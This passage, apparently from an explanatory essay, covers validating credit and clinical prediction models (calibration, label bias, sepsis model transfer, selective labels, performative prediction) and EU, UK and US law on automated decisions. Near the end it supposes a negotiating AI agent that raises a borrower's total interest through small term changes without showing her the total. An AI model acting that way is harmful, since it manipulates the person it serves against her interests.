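Calibration can hide errors in the same way. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants with an 8% score, 800 are employees and 200 are self-employed. If 48 of the employees and 32 of the self-employed default, the total is 80, or 8%, and the score looks accurate. But the default rate is 6% for employees and 16% for the self-employed. The lender would approve self-employed people at a risk it would otherwise refuse, and many of them would end up with debts they can't repay. It might also refuse employees near the threshold who could have repaid their loans.

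The lender can find this by counting each group separately. Among 200 people it would expect 16 defaults, and 32 is more than four standard deviations above that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues similarly break down their results by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about looking up words in well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. In an average over all the questions, the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out.

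This method needs more data than small groups provide. Among 25 self-employed applicants under 30, the lender would expect two defaults, but four could easily occur by chance. A good result for such a group is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, and a lender that checks hundreds of small groups will find some that look bad by chance.

A single applicant has no frequency to check, since she either repays this loan or doesn't. She also belongs to many groups, each with its own default rate. In the Brier example, one model gave everybody 8% and the other gave half of the same people 2% and the rest 14%. Both were perfectly calibrated, although their estimates differed for every applicant. So if an applicant challenges her score, the lender can't answer by citing its calibration results. It has to check the facts in her file, such as whether the credit bureau recorded her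 one missed payment twice.

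## Why predictions must be checked against outcomes

If the credit bureau has recorded the woman's missed payment twice, the lender can correct the mistake on the day she applies, but it can't find out that day whether 8% was a good estimate. If the loan runs for three years, the lender may wait three years for the final answer. By then, at 1,000 applications a day, it will have scored about a million more people with the same model.

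Some predictions are much easier to check than others. When a model flags bleeding on a head scan, a second doctor can look at the same scan within the hour. But a prediction about an applicant who is then refused can never be checked, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

The lender can shorten the wait by counting early problems, such as payments missed in the first six months. But someone who stops paying at once may have lied on the application, while someone who defaults in the third year may have lost a job. A model could be good at detecting false applications but poor at predicting who would keep paying after losing a job.

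### What banks check

SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on bank models, divides validation into three parts. Its full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls the first part conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. They can do this before any loan has ended. In the loan model, they might notice that $x_3$ is based on the new loan and the applicant's income but not her other debts, so a woman who already owes €60,000 gets the same 8% as one who owes nothing. They could also ask the developers for an out-of-time test, which involves fitting the model to loans from earlier years and testing it on later ones.

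Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose that loans scored at 8% default at a rate of 12%, and that the model underestimates the odds of default by the same factor at every score. The lender can then correct it by changing only the constant, which has to rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.12}{0.88} - \ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx 0.45$$

Raising the constant from −3.0 to −2.55 raises the woman's score from 7.9% to 11.9%, so the lender would now refuse her. If only self-employed borrowers had defaulted more than expected, this correction would make everyone else's scores too high. The lender would instead need to rebuild the model, perhaps with employment status as an input.

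Ongoing monitoring checks for changes after release, such as new products, different customers or a weaker economy. Statisticians call such changes drift when they alter a model's inputs or what those inputs imply about the outcome. Staff can spot changed inputs quickly. If the share of applicants with a missed payment doubles in a month, they can ask the credit bureau about it before any of those loans default. But if rents rise and a missed payment comes to mean a higher risk of default, the inputs may look the same, and staff will learn of the change only from later defaults.

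All this work needs what the guidance calls "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be honest about it, and have the standing to get it changed. For example, a statistician whose bonus depends on how many loans are made isn't independent, and a junior analyst whose reports nobody has to answer lacks standing.

The Federal Reserve gives banks a lot of freedom in how they arrange validation. The reviewers don't have to work in a separate department, and a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the seller won't reveal the code.

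A more serious gap is that the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. When the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it loses a small profit, but the applicant may lose the car she needed to get to work. A bank could follow the guidance closely and give her loss no weight.

### Measuring the wrong outcome

Outcomes analysis compares a score with the outcome the developers chose to predict, so it can't reveal that they chose badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes a case of this in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider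 anyone above the 55th. The programme was for patients with the greatest needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance records.

The researchers had data from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

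The model didn't use race as an input. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to getting care and less trust in doctors. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

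They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model's group.

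A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, supports this diagnosis with a different measure. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced costs, although differences remained among patients at lower risk. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of inputs in the same case, which matters because an input can predict the label for the wrong reason. People who live far from a clinic may cost less because they see a doctor less often, so adding distance to the model would lower their scores even though they are no healthier.

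The lender's label has a similar weakness, because a borrower who repays by taking out a more expensive loan elsewhere still counts as a success.

### Moving to a new setting

A model can also work in one place and fail in another. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to American hospitals, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis.

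The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC measured in Michigan was 0.63.

The results also differed because the two tests defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Still, results from other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a combined AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from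 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

These findings concern the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. For the table, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

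| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The model's AUC is highest at MetroHealth, yet four out of five visits it flagged there were false alarms, because sepsis is rare there. Oregon's alerts were right more often despite a lower AUC. Thresholds also don't transfer between sites. At Michigan, the model already misses 40% of cases with a threshold of 14, and it would miss even more with Emory's threshold of 37. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, so the improvement had not reached them.

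A lender that expands abroad could have the same problem. If the foreign credit bureau records a payment as missed after five days instead of thirty, the weight of 0.55 would also apply to people who were only slightly late.

### No outcomes for the people refused

The lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, with an average score of 5%, and refuses the other 300, with an average score of 20%. If 35 of the 700 default, as the model predicted, the model looks accurate. The model also predicts 60 defaults among the 300 people refused, but perhaps only 30 of them would have defaulted. The lender would then have turned away 270 reliable borrowers instead of 240, and it could not tell this from its records.

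As a result, the lender sees only one of its two kinds of mistake. If it wrongly approves someone, the default appears in the data and gives it a reason to be stricter, but no data show that a person it refused would have repaid, so it never gets a reason to be more generous.

Loan officers' good judgment can make the problem worse. Suppose the model gives 100 applicants a 15% chance of default each. The officers approve only the 20 who have a guarantor, which isn't recorded in the model's data, and one of the 20 defaults. The lender then retrains the model on its approved loans, and the model now predicts a 5% chance of default for similar applicants. If the lender then switches to use (c), the software will approve the next 100 such applicants, with or without a guarantor, and about 15 will default.

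This also happens at real companies. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization* that Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning for loans, has default data only for people who received a loan. HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people whom employers have already hired.

The lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants at random whom it would normally refuse. A 9% threshold implies that a default costs it about ten times what it earns on a good loan. Suppose these amounts are €5,060 and €500. If the scores are right, 24 of every 200 people who score 12% will default, and lending to 200 of them would cost the lender about €33,000. If only 12 default, the scores were probably too high, and the lender has been refusing people it should have approved.

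That's a small cost for a large lender, but some of those 200 people will end up with debts they can't repay. The experiment is harder to justify in other fields. A court, for example, can't easily release defendants at random to find out which are dangerous.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The lender's estimate of the woman's chance of default may change that chance. If the lender charges riskier borrowers more interest, their payments rise and more of them default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

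Imagine a group of similar borrowers who would default 6% of the time at the lender's lowest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk $p$ raises their interest enough to add a quarter of a point to the actual default rate $q$:

$$q = 0.06 + 0.25\,p$$

The lender starts with a prediction of 6%, and 7.5% default. It retrains the model to predict 7.5%, and 7.9% default. After a few more rounds the numbers settle where prediction and outcome agree:

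$$p = \frac{0.06}{1-0.25} = 0.08$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. Outcomes analysis would show nothing wrong, because the predicted and actual default rates are both 8%, even though the prediction caused a quarter of those defaults.

A stable model isn't always the best one, even when judged only by its error. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error on the outcomes it brings about. In the example, the expected Brier score is 0.0736 at the stable point. If the model predicted 0%, everyone would get the lowest rate, 6% would default, and the score would fall to 0.0600. The prediction would be wrong, but borrowers would be better off. Low error is still a bad goal for the lender here, because the error would also be low if nearly everyone defaulted.

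Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of actual risk, the numbers in the example would keep growing until they hit a limit. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest possible error. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes similar results for several competing models and for generative models that learn from their own output, as long as little enough of that output enters the new training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the idea to language models, which can lose some of the variety of human writing when they are repeatedly trained on generated text.

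Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. If doctors had followed the model and stopped sending them there, they would have removed the treatment that kept the risk low. The lender would risk the same mistake if it offered struggling borrowers smaller payments, then retrained the model on their good repayment records.

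The sepsis alerts may be performative in a subtler way, by helping to create the cases that confirm them. The 2026 study counted a case only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to doubt that the effect was large. Sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals introduced the new model, and they had already been using alerts from the old one.

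To measure such an effect, the lender could offer its lowest rate to a random sample of borrowers regardless of their scores. If 6% of them default, compared with 8% of similar borrowers who paid higher rates, the higher rates caused the difference.

### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues think these problems come from the whole approach, so better engineering won't remove them. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. This definition includes the default score but excludes a hand-written age rule and a model that only imitates loan officers' past decisions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and chose eight to study in detail, including systems for bail, hiring, child protection and lending.

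Wang and colleagues list seven flaws. Three mostly repeat the problems above: a poorly chosen target, training data that doesn't match the place of use, and good predictions that lead to bad decisions. Another is that some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, can use 137 facts about each person. They cite research by Dressel and Farid in which a simple formula with two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, and people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did no worse than COMPAS.

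Their fifth flaw is unequal error between groups, which has a mathematical cause. Suppose a lender's model scores every applicant's risk of default as either 5% or 20%, these scores match the actual default rates in both groups, and the lender refuses everyone who scores 20%. In a group of 1,000 employees, 900 score 5% and 100 score 20%. Of the 935 who would repay, the lender refuses 80, or 9%. In a group of 1,000 self-employed people, half get each score. Of the 875 who would repay, the lender refuses 400, or 46%. A self-employed person who would repay is therefore about five times as likely to be refused as an employee who would, although the model is calibrated for both groups. When groups default at different rates, a calibrated model generally cannot equalise these errors.

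The sixth flaw is that a serious appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The last flaw is that people adapt to whatever a model measures. Some take out shop credit cards to improve their credit scores, though this makes them no better at repaying loans.

Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should first have to show how it avoids all seven flaws. They would ask less of systems that do little harm, such as one that chooses who gets holiday advertisements, and of private companies whose customers can go elsewhere.

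The evidence is more uneven than this conclusion suggests. The researchers checked eight systems for seven flaws, and for 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. For Upstart, the system most like the invented lender's, they had only such evidence for six of the seven flaws. They reply that companies publish too little for outsiders to do better. That's a good reason to demand more information from Upstart, but it doesn't establish that its model has the flaws.

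### Whether people predict any better

The bigger difficulty is that somebody still has to decide who gets a loan. A loan officer also sees outcomes only for the people she approves. She too may choose a poor target, by mistaking an applicant's confidence for reliability, and applicants can learn what impresses her. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased.

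The health-care study offers some evidence on this, because doctors made many of the final choices about who joined the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each group with similar scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' records but corrected only a small part of the model's error.

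The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), examined bail decisions in New York City, where judges decided whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court. The judges had released many defendants whose predicted risk was very high. The researchers estimated that by following the model's ranking, judges could have reduced crime without jailing more people, or jailed fewer people without increasing crime.

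Selective labels were a problem in this study too, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they receive similar cases. The same method would work for loan officers. Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 70 of a similar 100. We can remove the 20 loans that the model rates most likely to default from the lenient officer's 90, then compare the remaining 70 with the strict officer's 70. The outcomes of the model's 70 are all known because the lenient officer approved them. If they include fewer defaults, the model chose better than the strict officer.

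This is strong evidence that judges' predictions are poor, but it came from a simulation. Real judges may ignore a score, or follow it only when it agrees with them. The comparison also leaves out other solutions. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is all you need because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that such cases are rare. For example, a court can help defendants attend their hearings instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss them.

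So the seven flaws are a good reason to test a prediction system against the alternatives before using it, but not to assume that the alternatives are better. A lender that goes back to relying on its loan officers should also have to show how well they choose. Wang and colleagues propose partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. If the lender used a lottery for doubtful cases, it would help with this testing by showing how people the lender used to refuse repay their loans.

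### Whether better predictions help anyone

A model can be more accurate than human judgement and still help no one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) belongs to a line of research that treats a prediction system as an intervention and evaluates it by how its use affects people.

By that standard, the 2026 sepsis study is encouraging but incomplete. In the cases it caught, the new model typically raised the alarm between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site, which leaves time to treat patients earlier. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. If each alert took five minutes, that would be about two to three hours of work, time they would have to take from other patients.

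Some predictions also come too late to help. Epic advises against relying on the new model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already begun by the end of that hour with no blood count available, and the study left these cases out of its accuracy figures. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) is about the same general trade-off between acting early and waiting for more information.

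Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does. A hospital could show the alerts for a random half of its patients and compare how the two halves fare. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues ran a randomised trial like this in an emergency department and reported in 2022 that an early warning system led to faster antibiotics. Faster treatment is closer to what patients need than a high AUC, but it doesn't by itself show that more patients survive.

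## When an output becomes a decision

A lender can't decide whom to refuse from a default score alone, even a perfectly calibrated one. It also has to compare the harm of a default with the benefit of a repaid loan, and choose whose harms and benefits to count.

### What the threshold adds to the score

Suppose, in round figures, that the lender loses €5,000 when a borrower defaults and earns €500 when one repays. If the probability of default is $p$, its expected profit on a loan is

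$$500\,(1-p) - 5{,}000\,p$$

This is above zero when

$$p < \frac{500}{500+5{,}000} \approx 9.1\%$$

which is where the lender's threshold of about 9% comes from. At 8%, the woman who wants €10,000 brings an expected profit of €60. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so if a €20,000 loan doubles both, the threshold stays the same.

Now suppose the lender's accountants include the cost of chasing debts and find that a default costs €7,500. The limit falls to 500/8,000, or 6.25%, and a loan with an 8% risk of default would lose €140 on average. The lender now refuses her, although her file, the model and its prediction are the same.

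A tester could follow thousands of borrowers with an 8% score and find that exactly 8% of them default, but that result is compatible with both thresholds. Accuracy still matters, because the calculation uses 8% as the true risk. If 12% of these borrowers default, the lender loses €160 per loan even with the lower cost figure. But once the scores are accurate, more testing can't show whether the threshold is acceptable.

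The lender can work out its own losses from its accounts. The loan's value to the applicant is harder to estimate. She might buy a car that gets her to a better job, or she might default and spend years suffering the consequences. The last two rows below assume that a loan she repays is worth €1,000 to her.

| Costs the lender counts | Gain if she repays | Loss if she defaults | Threshold | Applicant at 8% |
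|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | €500 | €5,000 | 9.1% | Approved |
| Its own, including debt collection | €500 | €7,500 | 6.25% | Refused |
| First row plus hers, if a default costs her €2,500 | €1,500 | €7,500 | 16.7% | Approved |
| First row plus hers, if a default costs her €15,000 | €1,500 | €20,000 | 7.0% | Refused |

Counting the applicant's interests can therefore make the lender more generous or stricter. Research on past borrowers could narrow down what a default costs them, but it couldn't show whether a euro of the applicant's loss should count as much as a euro of the lender's, as the table assumes.

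A named person at the lender should approve these figures and answer for them, including the costs to applicants. If a software company ships the system with the threshold preset to 9%, it has made the lender's choice without knowing the lender's losses or meeting the applicants. The prediction already depends on a judgement about what counts as a default, and the threshold adds a separate judgement about how to act on the prediction.

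### A credit score that counted as a decision

The 8% on an officer's screen isn't yet a decision in the ordinary sense, but EU law sometimes treats a score as one.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 plainly covers use (c), in which software applies the threshold and sends out the answer.

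SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was a harder case because it sells scores to banks and doesn't lend. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on its scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

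The Court rejected that defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. SCHUFA had produced OQ's score automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

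It also had a practical reason. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ the detailed information that Article 22 cases require. The bank would have owed that information but generally couldn't have supplied it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sells it to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, and only information when SCHUFA sells it to a bank that also studies payslips. This is awkward for an agency, which now has to know what its customers do with its scores. But if the companies' own description settled the matter, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by calling its scores information.

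The invented lender calculates its own scores, so the same company has the formula and makes the final decision. It is therefore uncertain how far the judgment applies to uses (a) and (b), where an officer must act before the applicant gets an answer. The score would play a "determining role" if the officers refused nearly everyone above 9%. Baum and Laux would still call those officers gates, because no answer goes out without them, but the Court was more interested in how often the answer followed the score.

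### Shortlists, signatures and small steps

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20. The ranking is a recommendation for those 20 people, since the recruiter may prefer number 14 to number 1, but it is a decision for the other 480, because nobody will read their applications. If the recruiter read all 500 in ranked order, the ranking would be a recommendation for everyone, although the recruiter might tire and read the last ones less carefully.

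Employers often miss this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of it. Interviews with 30 employers can't show how common the mistake is, but the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* describes software that screens CVs or ranks candidates as a textbook case of automated decision-making.

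The officer who always agrees is harder to classify. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what this involvement requires. Someone has to review each person's outcome while they can still change it, so spot checks aren't enough. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system's limits, and the relevant facts. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

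An officer who agrees with the software a thousand times in a row could still meet all of these conditions, because a careful reader will usually reach the same answer as a good model. To check whether officers are using their own judgment, the lender could give them copies of one file with different scores, 5% on some and 13% on others. The score may influence even a careful officer, but if nearly every answer changes with it, the score is determining the outcome and the officer's signature adds little.

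The British and EU approaches may disagree about a careful officer who nearly always agrees with the model's score. Under the ICO's draft, her careful review makes the decision a human one. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a regulator could argue that the score still plays a determining role because refusals follow it almost every time. The British approach is better in principle, since it doesn't penalise a lender for having an accurate model. But an outsider can count refusals much more easily than check whether an officer thought about them.

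An agent raises a different problem because it can make a decision through a series of steps that don't individually look like decisions. Suppose the negotiating agent first offers the applicant €10,000 over three years at 8% interest. In each of its next four messages, it adds six months to the term and a quarter of a percentage point to the rate. Each change lowers her monthly payment but adds roughly €300 to the total she repays. She ends up with a five-year loan at 9%, and the total interest has risen from about €1,280 to about €2,450.

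SCHUFA involved one score, so the judgment doesn't settle whether small steps add up to a significant decision. It is sensible to treat the final contract as the decision, because it sets what she has to pay. The lender could argue that she accepted every change, but she may have done so without seeing the total, which the agent could easily have shown her. The ICO's draft supports a broad view, since it mentions "dynamic pricing" as something that may significantly affect people's choices. It also advises companies to protect everyone if they can't tell who will be seriously affected.

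The same draft excludes systems that only apply a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The lender's age rule would probably be excluded, because the lender made its decision when it adopted the rule. Officials had also set Robodebt's averaging rule in advance, but nobody had decided whether a particular man owed A$5,850. The ICO could still treat such a rule as covered, because averaging analyses personal information to reach a conclusion about someone's income. But a department that wanted to avoid the safeguards could argue that the exclusion applies, and the final guidance should rule out that argument.

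### Rules outside the EU

Lawmakers in Britain and two American states have drawn the line in different places.

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | A ban with three exceptions, plus safeguards | In force, with changes proposed |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
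| California, SB 947 | Firing or discipline that relies solely or primarily on an automated system | A ban on sole reliance; otherwise a human check and written notice | Signed; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Important decisions that an automated tool materially influences | Disclosure, correction of data and, in some cases, human review | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

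Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's summary of the British change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can therefore adopt use (c) without first finding an exception, unless it relies on sensitive information such as health data or on one legal basis that the Act rules out. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

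The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an official approved every decision unread, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because the official had the opportunity to reject them.

The ICO closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) explains that the ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice, under regulations due to come into force on 12 May. More detail on meaningful involvement would help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

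In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the EU's rule by rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may automate significant decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the present wording, an applicant can argue that use (c) isn't necessary, because an officer could read her file.

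Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must have a human corroborate it, but the Act doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could therefore skip the check by claiming that a score was only one of several factors. The Act also doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the 480 applicants whom the recruiter never considered.

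California Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and argued that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would cover part of the problem and help workers understand how automated tools use their data (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

Colorado's test is the broadest of the four because it can apply even when a human makes the decision. The National Law Review explains that a tool materially influences a decision when it plays a meaningful role in it. That could include use (a), where an officer weighs the 8% along with everything else she knows. But the state has reduced what companies must do. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act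 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement law.

### Reasons an applicant can use

People can't contest a decision sensibly if they don't know what it was based on. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she then received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, and claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more.

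An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a proper explanation, or at least better reasons for withholding one. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula and the value it gave to each factor. The expert also wanted a year of scores from the same calculation, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

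The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for her to contest the result, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

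That suggestion is useful, but it leaves the lender a lot of choice. Suppose the credit bureau's duplicate entry has pushed the applicant's score to 13% and the lender refuses her. Each of these statements is true:

- With one missed payment instead of two, she would have got the loan.
- With ten years in her job instead of five, she would have got the loan.
- If she had asked for €1,900 instead of €10,000, she would have got the loan.

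Only the first is likely to make her notice the mistake. If the lender sent her the third, it would explain the result accurately, but she would still get a smaller loan. The lender should therefore also show her all the inputs. The CJEU treats access to one's own data as a separate right, partly so that people can check whether the data are correct.

A change of threshold is even easier to hide. If the lender has just lowered its limit to 6.25%, it could truthfully tell a woman with an 8% score that she would have been approved if she had no missed payments. But she would also have been approved a month earlier with the same file. The threshold seems to be part of the principles the lender actually applied, so an honest explanation would mention it.

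### Who can change the answer

The applicant also needs to reach a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the refusal and permission to look beyond the original file. If the person who answers her complaint can only read the 13% back to her, she hasn't received human intervention.

California's law is weak on the last point because it lets an employer corroborate a decision using the same data that the system used. A loan officer who did this would compare the 13% with a credit file showing two missed payments and conclude that everything matched. She would find the error only by asking for a bank statement. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which review works. Software flags an employee for chronic absence, and a person who opens the employee's file sees that the absences were protected leave.

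The timing of the notice also matters. In California, the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact, but this notice comes with the decision or after it. Notice at that point may be early enough for a refused borrower, who can still get the loan, but a fired worker has already started losing wages. An employer should therefore ask for the worker's side before it acts.

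Reversing the decision gives the applicant her €10,000, but it doesn't make up for the six weeks she spent without it. If she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime, the original lender would have to pay the difference to leave her no worse off. The credit bureau also has to correct its record, or the next lender will repeat the mistake. The GDPR gives people rights to correction and compensation, and the CJEU sees access to information as a way to use them.

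When several companies are involved, they may have agreed in advance who pays. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory automated decisions. A software company couldn't use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to a lender. Both companies therefore have a reason to look for problems before the system goes into use.

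### Errors that complaints miss

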